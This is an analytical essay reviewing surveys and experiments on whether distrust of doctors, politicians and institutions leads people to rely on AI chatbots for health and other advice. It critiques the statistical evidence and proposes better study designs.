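KFF's May poll (KFF, 2026) came closer to measuring distrust by asking whether people had a doctor or other provider they trusted to answer their health questions. Sixteen percent did not. KFF acknowledges that some of them may distrust their doctor and others may not have one. Access to care seems to matter a great deal, since 36% of people without a trusted provider were uninsured, compared with 7% of those with one.

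Suppose a researcher finds that people without a trusted provider are more likely to ask AI for health advice. Some of that gap would exist even if distrust had no effect, because more of them are uninsured. Texas 2036 reports, from KFF's poll of February and March, that 40% of uninsured adults and 31% of insured adults had used AI for health. If insurance were all that mattered, AI use in each group would be:

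- Without a trusted provider: 0.36 × 40% + 0.64 × 31% = 34.2%
- With a trusted provider: 0.07 × 40% + 0.93 × 31% = 31.6%

The predicted gap in AI use between the groups is about 2.6 percentage points, which is the 29-point difference in their insurance rates multiplied by the 9-point difference in AI use between uninsured and insured people. If the actual gap were 10 points, other causes would account for more than 7 of them.

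The prediction is imprecise. If the uninsured share was the same in both polls, only about 150 of the 1,343 respondents in the earlier one were uninsured. The true difference in AI use between uninsured and insured adults could be anywhere from close to zero to about twice the measured difference, which would put the predicted gap between zero and about 5 points. The prediction also depends on the kind of advice. KFF found no difference by insurance in the use of AI for physical health, but 30% of uninsured and 14% of insured adults had used it for mental health, which gives a predicted gap of 4.6 points.

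Even a larger gap might not come from distrust. Adults under 50 are more likely than older adults both to lack a trusted provider and to use chatbots for health. Insured people may face high charges or wait weeks for an appointment. A researcher would have to account for age, income, insurance and waiting times before attributing any remaining gap to distrust.

In May, KFF asked about both AI use and trusted providers, so it could calculate the gap in AI use between people with and without a trusted provider, but its report relates each to vaccine myths instead. About 400 respondents lacked a trusted provider. Comparing them with everyone else would have a margin of error of roughly 8 points after allowing for the poll's weighting, so even a poll this large would miss a modest effect of distrust.

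A better survey would split KFF's question into separate questions about whether people have a regular provider, whether they could see that provider within a few days at a price they can afford, and whether they trust what the provider tells them. The most informative comparison is among people who can easily see their regular provider. If those who distrust their provider use AI more than those who trust theirs, lack of access can't be the reason.

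About 10% of US adults have insurance but no provider they trust, since 64% of those without a trusted provider are insured. Some of them have no regular doctor, so the share who distrust the doctor they have is smaller. In the Annenberg survey, 8% of adults lacked confidence in their own provider, which suggests a similar order of magnitude. A pollster would have to screen about 5,000 adults or more to find 500 such people to compare with a trusting group.

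### AI use and belief in vaccine myths

KFF designed its May poll mainly to study belief in false claims about vaccines. It asked about four: that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine has been proven to cause autism, that COVID-19 vaccines have killed more people than the virus, that mRNA vaccines can change a person's DNA, and that measles vaccines are more dangerous than measles. Respondents could call each one definitely true, probably true, probably false or definitely false.

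Among adults who ask AI for health advice at least weekly, 35% said the autism claim was definitely or probably true, compared with 20% of those who never ask. Fewer than one in ten adults called any of the claims definitely true, and at least half answered "probably true" or "probably false" on each. People who used AI for health were also somewhat more likely to belong to what KFF calls the "mixed middle", whose answers varied from claim to claim and were often uncertain. So the typical weekly user who leans toward the myth seems to be unsure, which may be why they are asking questions.

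One possible explanation for the 15-point difference is that chatbots mislead people by endorsing the myth or failing to correct it. KFF did not record what the chatbots told anyone, so the poll can't confirm this. Views of the autism claim have not changed notably in KFF's polls over the past few years, even as AI use has grown, but that doesn't rule out this explanation. Weekly use rose by 7 points between June 2024 and May 2026. If weekly use raised belief among users by the full 15 points, national belief would have risen by only about one point (0.07 × 15), too little for a poll with a 3-point margin of error to detect.

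People who already doubt vaccines may instead be more likely to ask AI. A mother who suspects that her paediatrician is hiding something may turn to a chatbot because she thinks it has no reason to lie (substitution) or because she hopes it will agree with her (shopping for agreement). The poll can't distinguish between these explanations. KFF found that parents who had skipped or delayed recommended vaccines were more likely than other parents to lean toward the autism myth (57% to 30%), but their doubt may have come before that decision and had nothing to do with whether they asked AI.

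Or something else may lead people both to ask AI and to believe the myth. KFF reports that the link between AI use and belief remained significant after it controlled for factors like age, race and ethnicity, education and party, so weekly users probably don't lean toward the myth merely because they are younger or more often belong to one party. But KFF names insurance as a control only in its analysis of trusted providers, and it doesn't mention controlling for distrust, social media use, health problems or a habit of searching for health information. Controls also can't show whether belief or AI use came first.

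Social media use may explain some of the difference. Of those who use it at least weekly for health information, 37% leaned toward the autism myth, compared with 16% of those who never do. The calculation used for insurance can show roughly how much this could explain. Suppose, for simplicity, that everyone either uses social media weekly for health information or never does, and that half of weekly AI users and 15% of people who never ask AI are weekly social media users. Social media would then account for a gap of about 7 points (0.35 × 21), or half of the observed difference. To account for all of it, weekly social media use would have to differ by about 71 points between the two AI groups.

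Lack of a trusted provider probably explains less. Among people without one, 46% leaned toward believing the claim about COVID-19 vaccine deaths, compared with 24% of those with one. This link held after KFF controlled for insurance and demographics. If the gap for the autism myth were also 22 points, and if 30% of weekly AI users and 12% of never-users lacked a trusted provider, that lack would explain about 4 of the 15 points. For it to explain all 15, about 85% of the people without a trusted provider would have to be weekly AI users.

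KFF says weekly AI users were more likely than never-users to endorse myths about measles and mRNA vaccines, but it doesn't report this difference for the claim about COVID-19 vaccine deaths. People without a trusted provider were almost twice as likely as others to lean toward that claim. If weekly AI users were mostly people who had lost trust in their doctors, they should be more likely to lean toward it too. Suspicion of health agencies or drug companies could still play a part, since someone can trust their own doctor and distrust both.

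Re-interviewing the same people would help more than adding controls. Chatbots would be a more plausible cause of the belief if people who started asking AI then became more likely to believe the myth than similar people who hadn't started. If people who already believed the myth were quicker to start asking AI, their belief would be a more plausible reason for asking. Pollsters would then also need to ask what these people thought of their doctors and what answer they had hoped to get.

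### Whether people trust chatbots more than elected representatives

Outside health, the best-known figure comes from the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation that surveys about 1,000 people around the world every few months. Its *How the World Lives with AI* states that "58% of people trust AI chatbots more than elected representatives", which sounds as if participants compared the two.

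The 58% figure is almost certainly the share of participants who trusted chatbots, not the share who trusted them more than politicians. According to Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, participants rated how far they trusted AI chatbots to act in their best interests, and the organisation compared these ratings with those for other groups, such as faith and community leaders. Two secondary reports on the fourth round, from 2025, Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* and Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025), both report that 58% trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28% trusted elected officials to do so.

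With these figures, the proportion who trusted chatbots but not elected officials could be anywhere from 30%, if everyone who trusted officials also trusted chatbots, to 58%, if nobody trusted both. The estimate of trust in chatbots also varies. The Collective Intelligence Project's index for the year gives 55% rather than 58%, and its *People are relying on AI for emotional support*, which combines three rounds, gives 50%.

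One question did compare AI with politicians directly, by asking participants whether AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. About 37% agreed, and the Collective Intelligence Project found a similar 36.6% in a later round of 1,103 participants. That is a substantial minority, but well below 58%. The two questions also differ in content, since a person may trust a chatbot to help with a tax form without wanting it to set tax policy.

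The sample is also a problem. The Collective Intelligence Project calls its participants "a representative sample of the globe", but its *How the World Lives with AI* reports results one would expect from keen users of AI, such as 67% using it for emotional support at least monthly. The organisation's *Global Dialogues* explains that participants are recruited through Prolific, an online platform for paid research, for online sessions of up to an hour, so people who rarely use the internet are unlikely to be included.

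*The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield, 2026) measures how well these samples match the world's population. The index is 1 minus the share of a sample that would have to move to other categories to match that population. When people were divided by country, gender and age, the fourth round scored 0.36, so about 64% of its sample would have to move. No sample of 1,000 could score much above 0.79, because there are too many categories to fill. If the responses were weighted to correct the imbalance, the round's roughly 1,050 participants would provide about as much information as 233 people drawn at random. That would raise the margin of error on the 58% from about 3 points to about 6.

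That is still far too small to erase a 30-point lead over elected officials. But weighting can't correct for differences between a 60-year-old Kenyan woman who joins online studies and one who doesn't. The lead may hold among people who are comfortable online but be smaller or absent among others.

Even if the lead is accurate, it doesn't demonstrate substitution. Project Liberty infers that "trust is flowing away from institutions and toward digital companions", but the two percentages don't show whether the people who distrust politicians are the ones who trust chatbots. The same totals, 28% trusting elected officials and 58% trusting chatbots, could come from opposite patterns. If all of the 28% also trust chatbots, only 42% of everyone else does (30 of the remaining 72), and distrust of politicians goes with distrust of AI, as spillover predicts. If none of the 28% trust chatbots, 81%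 of everyone else does (58 of 72), as substitution predicts.

Participants in the same surveys trusted only family doctors and public research institutions more than chatbots, a less quoted result that is more relevant to health advice. Enock and Margetts found a similar order in the UK, where participants rated how much they trusted the accuracy of information from six sources. Experts and online search ranked above chatbots on every topic, including health and elections, and friends and family did so on every topic except climate change. Chatbots ranked above newspapers and television, and well above social media. The list didn't include elected representatives, so the UK results don't contradict the Collective Intelligence Project's finding that participants trusted chatbots more than them.

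Both surveys probably overstate trust in chatbots because they sampled too many regular users. Enock and Margetts also recruited through Prolific, and 93% of their participants had used a chatbot. The odds of trusting chatbots on health were 3.6 times as high for regular users as for other participants.

The published totals don't show whether people who trust health experts least are more or less likely than others to trust chatbots, but the UK data could. About 640 participants rated both experts and chatbots on health, and Enock and Margetts have made the anonymised answers public. Some people give every source a high rating, which would make trust in experts and trust in chatbots seem to rise and fall together, so the analysis should also account for each person's trust in search engines, friends and newspapers.

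## Testing whether distrust of people increases reliance on AI

Unlike a poll, an experiment can separate a preference for AI from differences in what the AI and the doctor told someone, because researchers can hold the advice constant and change only who seems to give it. Landrum and colleagues ran such an experiment in July 2025 with 1,502 US adults from an online panel that approximated the national population.

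The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three advisors: "Nurse Dobson", a registered nurse answering through a patient portal; an "AI nurse" custom-trained on medical data; or ChatGPT, presented as a general-purpose system. Participants then read three conversations in which a fictional person asked this advisor a question. One person asked whether to eat eggs while trying to lower cholesterol, another whether to go to the emergency room with chest discomfort, and the third whether to freeze her eggs for a later pregnancy.

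In the cholesterol and chest-pain conversations, half the participants read intuitive advice, which matched common expectations, and half read counterintuitive advice. Both kinds were accurate. For chest discomfort, the intuitive advice was to seek emergency care at once, and the counterintuitive advice was to treat acid reflux, because details in the conversation made a heart attack unlikely.

### Ratings of a nurse, an AI nurse and ChatGPT

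Participants found the human nurse's advice most credible, rating it 3.53 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.21 for ChatGPT's and 3.13 for the AI nurse's. They also agreed more strongly that the patient should follow the human nurse's advice, though this gap was small (3.36 out of 4, against 3.22 and 3.20). Since participants did not prefer AI advice on average, any substitution of AI for human advice would have to show up among the more distrustful participants.

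The content of the advice mattered about as much as its source. Participants rated the credibility of intuitive advice at 3.46 and counterintuitive advice at 3.12, and this gap was similar for all three advisors. The gap was 0.48 points in the chest-pain conversation and 0.20 in the cholesterol conversation. When participants judged whether the patient should follow the advice, its content made nearly twice as much difference as whether the advisor was a human or an AI.

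Whether advice seems intuitive depends on the person. The man with chest pain already thinks he has heartburn, so advice to go to hospital would surprise him. He might discount it whether it came from a nurse or a chatbot, and a researcher who tested only that advice could mistake his reaction for distrust of the advisor.

The egg-freezing conversation gave little support to the idea that machines seem to people to have no agenda. Landrum and colleagues predicted that participants would see less political bias in advice from an AI than in advice from the nurse, but ratings of bias did not differ by source. But the typical participant saw no political bias in any version, which left little room for a difference.

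### How medical skepticism changed the ratings

After the conversations, participants rated their advisor's competence and benevolence on seven-point scales and then answered four items on medical skepticism. The table shows the average ratings and how they correlated with skepticism.

| Advisor | Average competence | Correlation of skepticism with competence | Average benevolence | Correlation of skepticism with benevolence |
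|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human nurse | 5.60 | −0.08 (p = 0.10) | 5.39 | −0.13 (p = 0.005) |
| AI nurse | 4.82 | 0.18 (p < 0.001) | 4.76 | 0.03 (p = 0.44) |
| ChatGPT | 4.88 | −0.04 (p = 0.41) | 4.81 | −0.08 (p = 0.08) |

More skeptical participants rated the AI nurse as more competent, but not the human nurse or ChatGPT. This is a statistical interaction between skepticism and type of advisor. In Landrum and colleagues' regression, each additional standard deviation of skepticism was associated with a rating 0.16 standard deviations higher for the AI nurse. The slope was 0.22 lower for the human nurse (−0.06) and 0.21 lower for ChatGPT (−0.05).

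Almost all skeptics would still consider the human nurse more competent than the AI nurse, though by a smaller margin than other people do. At average skepticism, participants rated the human nurse 0.56 standard deviations higher, and this gap shrank by 0.22 for each additional standard deviation of skepticism. The gap would close at about 2.5 standard deviations above average skepticism (0.56 / 0.22). If skepticism follows a bell curve and the gap shrinks in a straight line, fewer than one adult in 100 is that skeptical.

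The relationship is also weak. A correlation of 0.18 means skepticism accounts for about 3% of the variation in ratings of the AI nurse's competence. Correcting for random error in the two scales raises the correlation only to about 0.23.

The interaction is probably not due to chance. Landrum and colleagues had not predicted it and describe the analysis as exploratory, which calls for caution. But the correlations for the AI nurse and the human nurse are about four standard errors apart, so the difference would remain significant after correcting for the roughly 30 coefficients in the same analysis.

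A bigger problem is that the study found no such effect for ChatGPT, which people actually use. With 487 participants in that group, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.13 to 0.05, so skepticism can't have raised ChatGPT's rating nearly as much as it raised the AI nurse's. Landrum and colleagues suggest that skeptics want medical expertise from outside the medical establishment, which the AI nurse seemed to offer and a general chatbot did not. They proposed this after seeing the result, and their experiment can't test it because the two AIs differed in name, familiarity and description. The result might also change if participants learned that a hospital ran the AI nurse.

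The ratings also fit poorly with the machine heuristic. If skeptics favoured the AI nurse because a machine has no motives, they should have rated it as more trustworthy and less biased. The benevolence scale covers both traits, but skepticism had a correlation of only 0.03 with the AI nurse's score on it. Skeptics did rate the human nurse as less benevolent, so they had some suspicion of her motives. The benevolence scale was less reliable than the competence scale (alpha of 0.66) and could have missed a small effect.

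Nobody in the experiment had to act on the advice. Landrum and colleagues related skepticism only to ratings of the advisor, and did not report whether skeptics were more willing to have the patient follow the AI nurse's advice. Since all the advice was accurate, a higher opinion of the AI nurse may have been more accurate too. The experiment is modest evidence that skepticism makes one kind of AI look more competent, but it is not evidence of over-reliance.

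### The evidence for "deferred trust"

In *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas report evidence of substitution, which they call "deferred trust". Their participants were 55 psychology and nursing students at a Colombian university, 45 of them women, with an average age of 19. The students rated how much they trusted AI, voice assistants, peers, adults and priests. They then read 30 situations, such as wanting to know when the light bulb was invented or wanting revenge on someone, and chose one of the five as a guide for each.

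The students chose an adult 35% of the time, AI 28% and a peer 25%. AI was most popular for factual questions, and in one group of nine situations it received 74% of the choices. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas then trained a machine-learning model for each of three situations in which most students preferred AI. The models used students' backgrounds and trust ratings to predict who would choose AI. In all three, lower trust in priests, peers and adults shifted the prediction towards AI. The models had an average precision of 0.86 to 0.88, which the paper describes as strong performance.

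Average precision measures how well a model ranks the students who chose AI above those who didn't. Whether 0.88 is a good score depends on how many students chose AI. If 80 out of 100 did, a model that listed them in random order would score about 0.80, because about 80% of the students in any part of the list would have chosen AI.

The paper does not give the share who chose AI in each of the three situations, but it can be estimated from other published figures. Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are correct, precision is the share of predicted AI choosers who really chose AI, and recall is the share of real AI choosers whom the model found. If *p* is the share of students who chose AI, then:

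accuracy = 1 − *p* × [1 − recall × (2 − 1/precision)]

For the first situation, accuracy is 0.609, precision 0.806 and recall 0.679, which gives a *p* of about 0.81. The other two situations give almost the same value. A random ranking of a large group would therefore have an average precision of about 0.81. The expected score is higher here because the procedure would normally test each model on about 11 students at a time, and random rankings average higher scores in small groups. With nine AI choosers among 11 students, a random order scores 0.85 on average, and the headline figures are barely better.

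ROC-AUC is a better guide because it does not rise simply when AI is a popular choice. It measures the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen student who picked AI than to a randomly chosen student who didn't, so random guessing scores 0.5. The three models scored 0.61, 0.54 and 0.63, with standard deviations of 0.15 to 0.24 across the test groups. Their predictions were correct 61% to 71% of the time, while always guessing "AI" would have been correct about 81% of the time. That comparison is a little unfair because the researchers deliberately gave extra weight to the rarer choice, but the models still seem to have little predictive power.

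Models this weak can't establish that distrust matters. The researchers used SHAP, a method that shows how much each input contributed to each of a model's predictions, even when those predictions are poor. Only about ten students in each situation chose anything other than AI, so one or two unusual students could have produced the pattern.

A fourth model offers better evidence. It predicted which students belonged to a group that chose AI more often across all 30 situations, with a ROC-AUC of 0.74. Lower trust in people was again associated with choosing AI. But this group chose AI only 33% of the time, compared with 28% for the whole sample.

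The forced choice is another difficulty because a student who distrusts priests has to pick someone or something else, which can raise AI's share even if the student's opinion of AI stays the same. Embarrassment kept students from asking their instructors in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, and it may also have raised AI's share here, since one situation was about finding out whether one is physically attractive.

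### Policing, hiring and finance

Skeptical people differ from others in many ways besides skepticism, such as their health and their experience of doctors. Researchers can't randomly assign people to be misdiagnosed, but they can give a random half of their participants a reason to suspect a particular human. Most of these experiments concern government, hiring or money.

In *Representative Bureaucracy and Attitudes Toward Automated Decision Making*, Miller and Keiser (2021) had 394 participants read a fictional news story about a local government that wanted to either post police officers or install a red-light camera at a dangerous intersection. Some saw a photograph of two Black officers with the story, and others saw two white officers. According to Université Laval's summary of the experiment, *Bureaucratie représentative et attitudes envers la prise de décision automatisée*, 59% of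 Black participants preferred the camera when shown white officers, compared with 43% when shown Black officers. The photograph did not significantly affect white participants' preferences.

Black participants who saw white officers were also more likely to rank the chance of being searched among their main concerns (36% against 16%). This suggests that they preferred the camera partly because of how they expected the officers to treat them. But only 116 participants were Black. If half saw each photograph, the 95% confidence interval for the 16-point difference runs from about −2 to 34 points, so the effect could be large or close to zero.

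Miller and Keiser recorded whether each person rated the camera above the police. The photograph of white officers may have lowered opinions of the police without raising opinions of the camera. A city that must choose between them needs to know only which one people prefer, but a patient who prefers a chatbot to a doctor may still ignore both. In another experiment on government decisions, members of racial minorities preferred minority officials to AI but had no clear preference between AI and officials from outside their own group.

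Three online experiments with US participants tested whether women favour an algorithm more in hiring when the human alternative is a man. In the first, unemployed people chose whether a person or an algorithm would assess their job prospects, and could win 50 cents if their assessment was better than another participant's. In the second, people imagined applying for their dream job, and in the third for a new role at their own company. The first two rows of the table show the percentage who chose the algorithm. The third shows the average preference on a scale from 1 (definitely the human) to 7 (definitely the algorithm).

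| Experiment | Women, if the human was a man | Women, if the human was a woman | Men, if the human was a woman | Men, if the human was a man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job prospects (76 women, 42 men) | 66% | 39% | 71% | 60% |
| Dream job (164 women, 226 men) | 46% | 25% | 36% | 26% |
| New role (288 women, 311 men) | 3.52 | 3.02 | 3.01 | 2.66 |

The evaluator's gender significantly affected women in all three experiments, though only just in the third (p = 0.0498), but did not significantly affect men in any. Men still moved towards the algorithm when the evaluator was a woman, and the effects for women and men did not differ significantly in any experiment. The results therefore do not establish that women turned to the algorithm because they expected discrimination from men. People may simply feel less comfortable being judged by someone of the other sex.

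Participants in the third experiment also rated how objective the algorithm and the human were. Women considered the algorithm more objective than a male manager and less objective than a female one, but the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.061). Even when the manager was a man, women on average slightly preferred him to the algorithm, with a mean of 3.52 on a scale whose midpoint was 4.

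Thinking about human bias can lead people to judge AI more favourably. The University of Exeter announcement *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* describes a YouGov survey of 11,000 people in eight European countries. Researchers asked participants how likely they were to face discrimination from human recruiters and from AI in public-sector hiring. Participants who considered human recruiters before AI judged AI more favourably than those who considered AI first. The announcement gives no effect sizes, so it is unclear whether the difference was large enough to change anyone's decision.

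The experiment most relevant to the man who thinks doctors are greedy comes from finance. In *Till Tech Do Us Part*, participants in an experimental market could delegate decisions to a human or an algorithmic financial advisor. They made real decisions and were concerned about the advisor's honesty. Fear of betrayal made them significantly less willing to delegate to the human, but had no such effect with the algorithm. Avoiding the human advisor's help reduced participants' earnings by 20%. Both advisors were equally likely to betray them, so participants' greater willingness to use the algorithm did not reflect a real difference in trustworthiness.

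Other experiments give less support to substitution. In *Ruled by robots* (2024), more than 60% of participants chose an algorithm over a human decision-maker, but concern about human bias did not explain their choice. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) simulated academic advising and varied how well a human advisor performed while an AI stepped in with corrections. The human's performance had no detectable effect on trust in the AI. The AI was always right when it stepped in, which may have left little room for trust in it to vary.

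The policing, hiring and finance experiments used random assignment, so they support the narrow causal claim that a reason to suspect a particular human can make a machine relatively more attractive. They don't show that people who have distrusted doctors for years rely more on chatbots. A photograph creates a brief suspicion of two strangers, while the man with chest pain has a settled view of a whole profession and may extend it to anything that profession helped create. The experiments by Landrum and colleagues and by Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas concern lasting attitudes, but neither assigned them randomly, so people's health, experience or self-confidence could explain the correlations.

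The setting matters too. When a chatbot tells the man to go to hospital, he has to decide whether to believe its advice. A job applicant choosing who will judge her doesn't face that decision, and neither does a driver at an intersection, who can't decline to be policed.

### Whether people follow AI advice that is wrong

Even if distrust increases reliance on AI, that is harmful only if the AI is wrong too often or the person gives up a better source. Shruthi Shekar and colleagues ran the best-known study of trust in wrong medical answers, first released as *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) and later published in *NEJM AI*. According to *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* (Hedrih, 2025), the researchers took 150 patients' questions and doctors' replies from an online forum and generated new answers with GPT-3. Four physicians then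 judged which AI answers were accurate.

Each of the three experiments had 100 participants. In the first, participants couldn't reliably tell AI answers from doctors' answers. In the second, they rated the trustworthiness of the accurate AI answers at 4.26 on average, the inaccurate AI answers at 4.06 and the doctors' answers at 3.85. Only the difference between the accurate AI answers and the doctors' answers was statistically significant. Participants were also about as willing to follow potentially harmful AI advice as to follow the doctors' advice.

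This is good evidence that people struggle to spot bad medical advice, but weaker evidence that they trust AI too much. The researchers didn't label the answers with a source until the third experiment, so the ratings in the second reflect how convincing the text was. In the third, participants on average trusted accurate AI answers more when the label named a doctor. A human label also increased trust on average in the experiment by Landrum and colleagues. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and current models make far fewer errors. The results may still describe how people react to a wrong answer, but they don't show how often people now receive one.

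People did better in a more recent survey, *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026). The 115 participants, mostly in Germany, the UK and Switzerland, saw 15 scripted chatbot answers about common health problems, including five wrong answers. Participants agreed that the advice was accurate in 75% of responses to the accurate answers, but in only 23% of responses to the wrong ones. They disagreed in 58% of responses to the wrong answers and were neutral in the rest. They also trusted the wrong answers about two points less than the accurate ones on a seven-point scale.

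They had more trouble with some serious symptoms. Only 42% spotted the inaccurate advice about chest pain, compared with 77% for heartburn. The researchers judged which answers were accurate without asking a clinician, and everyone saw the answers in the same order. The wrong answers may also have been easier to spot than GPT-3's, because the researchers had asked for them to be wrong.

Real conversations can be more persuasive than scripted answers. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) asked people 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then let them discuss five of these with an advisor and change their answers. Some participants had an AI assistant that always argued for the right answer, and others had one that always argued for the wrong answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation,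 they followed the accurate assistant 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. Without this feedback, the accurate assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the inaccurate one 48%.

Feedback is often missing or misleading in medicine. If a chatbot tells the man that he has heartburn and the pain fades overnight, he may conclude that the chatbot was right, even if he has heart disease. Jones and colleagues also found that participants followed AI advisors more often than human ones (83% against 65%), but the human advisors were other participants, and people might respond differently to a doctor.

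None of the reported results shows whether distrustful people were more likely to follow the wrong advice. Hedrih mentions no comparison between participants who trusted doctors and those who didn't. Denecke and Gabarron tested whether trust in the chatbot varied with age, gender, health literacy or previous use of chatbots for medical advice, and found no significant associations, but they did not include distrust. Jones and colleagues measured participants' susceptibility to persuasion and their knowledge of the subject, which are different from distrust of an institution. Distrustful people might follow wrong AI advice more often because they have rejected human advisors, or less often because they doubt advice from any source.

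### The experiment still needed

A researcher could test this by measuring people's distrust of doctors' motives and competence, and their confidence in managing their own health, about a week before the experiment. Participants would then answer medical questions, receive advice labelled as coming from a doctor or a chatbot, and answer again for a bonus. The advice would be correct on some questions and wrong on others, with identical wording under both labels. A control group would answer twice without advice, to show how often people change their answers anyway.

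If people substitute chatbots for doctors they distrust, more distrustful people should move further towards the chatbot's advice as well as less far towards the doctor's. A study could test whether any extra reliance is excessive by comparing how often trusting and distrustful participants adopt the chatbot's correct advice, and how often they keep their own correct answers when its advice is wrong.

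Measuring distrust beforehand would not show whether distrust caused the difference. The researcher could therefore also randomly assign participants to three groups. One group would learn that the doctor earns a fee for every test ordered. Another would learn that the doctor had misdiagnosed several patients, which raises doubts about competence without suggesting greed. The third would learn neither. If the machine heuristic explanation is correct, the fee should increase reliance on the chatbot more than the misdiagnoses do.

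The experiment would need a large sample. Suppose distrust correlates with reliance on the chatbot at 0.18, as it did with ratings of the AI nurse's competence, and doesn't correlate with reliance on the doctor. If the experiment measured each person's reliance once, it would need about 480 people per advisor to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But distrust may affect reliance only by changing how people rate the advisor. In that case, if ratings correlate with reliance at 0.43, as in the fact-checking experiment *Show me the evidence* (2026), the expected correlation between distrust and reliance is only about 0.08 (0.18 × 0.43). The experiment would then need about 2,600 people per advisor, although asking each person several questions would reduce this number.

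Participants should also make a decision with consequences outside the questionnaire. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of advice changed their behaviour when money was at stake. A health experiment could offer a free blood pressure check after the advice and record who books one and who turns up. The experiment should also let people look up the evidence before deciding. In *Show me the evidence*, people who trusted the AI less tended to use the underlying evidence more, so a distrustful person who follows a chatbot may have checked its answer first.

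## Testing whether distrust of institutions extends to AI

When a hospital adopts an AI tool, patients who distrust the hospital may distrust the tool as well. The clearest evidence of this spillover comes from *Patients’ Trust in Health Systems to Use Artificial Intelligence* (Nong and Platt, 2025), which reports a mid-2023 survey of 2,039 US adults. Of the respondents, 34% trusted their health care system to use AI responsibly, and 42% trusted it to make sure an AI tool would not harm them.

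### Trust in a health system's use of AI

Respondents with high trust in the health care system were far more likely to trust its use of AI, with an odds ratio of 4.29 (95% confidence interval 3.25 to 5.67). A group's odds are the number of people who gave an answer divided by the number who didn't, and the odds ratio is one group's odds divided by the other's. Readers can easily mistake it for a ratio of percentages, which exaggerates the difference when the answer is common. For example, if half of the respondents had high trust, and we ignore the other characteristics in the analysis, the odds ratio and the overall 34% imply that about 50% of the high-trust half and 19% of the low-trust half trusted the system's use of AI. The high-trust half would then have over four times the odds of trusting it (roughly 1 versus 0.23) but be less than three times as likely to.

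By contrast, respondents who had experienced discrimination while seeking care were less likely to trust the system's use of AI, with an odds ratio of 0.66 (0.48 to 0.92). That would be the difference between 36% and 27% of people trusting it. Nong and Platt included general trust in the same analysis, so discrimination seems to matter beyond its effect on general trust. Respondents who knew that AI can recommend treatments to doctors were not significantly more trusting than those who didn't.

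The main limitation is that the outcome question names the health system. Someone who expects a hospital to cut corners will doubt that it can use AI responsibly, and would probably say the same about new billing software. The man with chest pain could tell Nong and Platt that he doesn't trust his hospital to use AI, then go home and ask ChatGPT about his symptoms. Their survey shows that distrust of an institution extends to its use of AI, but did not cover AI that people use on their own.

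*Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics* reports interviews in which patients whose earlier care had gone well seemed to extend their trust in hospital staff to the AI the staff used. Because these patients had good experiences, the interviews reveal little about people who were treated badly.

### Choosing between a human and an AI diagnosis

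For *Diverse patients’ attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, Robertson, Woods and colleagues (2023) surveyed 2,675 US adults in early 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and recruited extra Black, Hispanic, Asian and Native American respondents. Each respondent imagined that they might have leukemia or sleep apnea, and that their doctor offered to send them either to a human specialist or to "Med-X", a clinic where an AI system did all the medical analysis. After weighting to match the US population, 53% chose the specialist and 47% the AI clinic.

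The table shows odds ratios for choosing the AI clinic. Respondents rated their trust in their provider, hospitals and AI companies from −5 to 5, and the last three rows give the change in odds for each extra point of trust.

| Characteristic | Odds ratio for choosing AI | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Black (compared with White) | 0.73 | Yes |
| Hispanic (compared with White) | 0.88 | No |
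| Asian (compared with White) | 0.85 | No |
| Native American (compared with White) | 1.37 | Yes |
| Politically conservative | 0.65 | Yes |
| Considers religion important | 0.64 | Yes |
| Trust in own provider, per point | 0.96 | No |
| Trust in hospitals, per point | 0.95 | No |
| Trust in AI companies, per point | 1.29 | Yes |

If distrust of hospitals extended to the AI clinic, people who trusted hospitals more should have chosen the AI clinic more often. They were instead estimated to be slightly less likely to choose it. Trust in AI companies mattered much more. Five extra points multiplied the odds of choosing AI by about 3.6 (1.29⁵).

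But Robertson and colleagues included all three trust measures in the same analysis, so the hospital figure reflects a comparison between people who trust AI companies equally. If distrust of hospitals also leads people to distrust AI companies, this comparison would hide the spillover.

Robertson and colleagues suggest that Black respondents may have avoided AI because of distrust rooted in structural racism. The respondents' trust ratings don't support this well. Before accounting for trust, the odds ratio for choosing AI was 0.84 for Black respondents and not significant. Accounting for trust widened the gap, though it should have narrowed if distrust explained it. Black respondents were more likely than White respondents to trust AI companies (57% vs. 49%) and only slightly less likely to trust hospitals (67% vs. 71%). Race is therefore a poor substitute for measuring distrust directly.

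The experiment also included a message that should have appealed to the man with chest pain. A random half of respondents read that drugmakers and insurers can bias doctors through financial relationships, and that the AI's designers had tested it to make sure its recommendations were unbiased. This had little effect on their choices (odds ratio 1.10, not significant). A similar message about racial bias did no better. Most respondents trusted their providers, so the message about money might still work on people who already think doctors are greedy. Robertson and colleagues did not report whether its effect differed between those people and other respondents.

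Two other messages had clearer effects. Respondents were more likely to choose AI if their doctor said studies had proven it more accurate than specialists (1.48) or if the clinic promised a 45-minute interview with a counsellor who would listen to their perspective (1.27).

The effect of the counsellor fits an explanation that Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, call uniqueness neglect, the worry that a machine will overlook what is particular about a patient. They found that people who considered themselves more unique resisted medical AI more strongly. The resistance disappeared when the care was described as personalised, when it was for somebody else, or when the AI only supported a human's decision. Their reply to critics, *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute* (2020), clarified that resistance to AI is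 one of several things people weigh in choosing a provider, so better accuracy could outweigh it.

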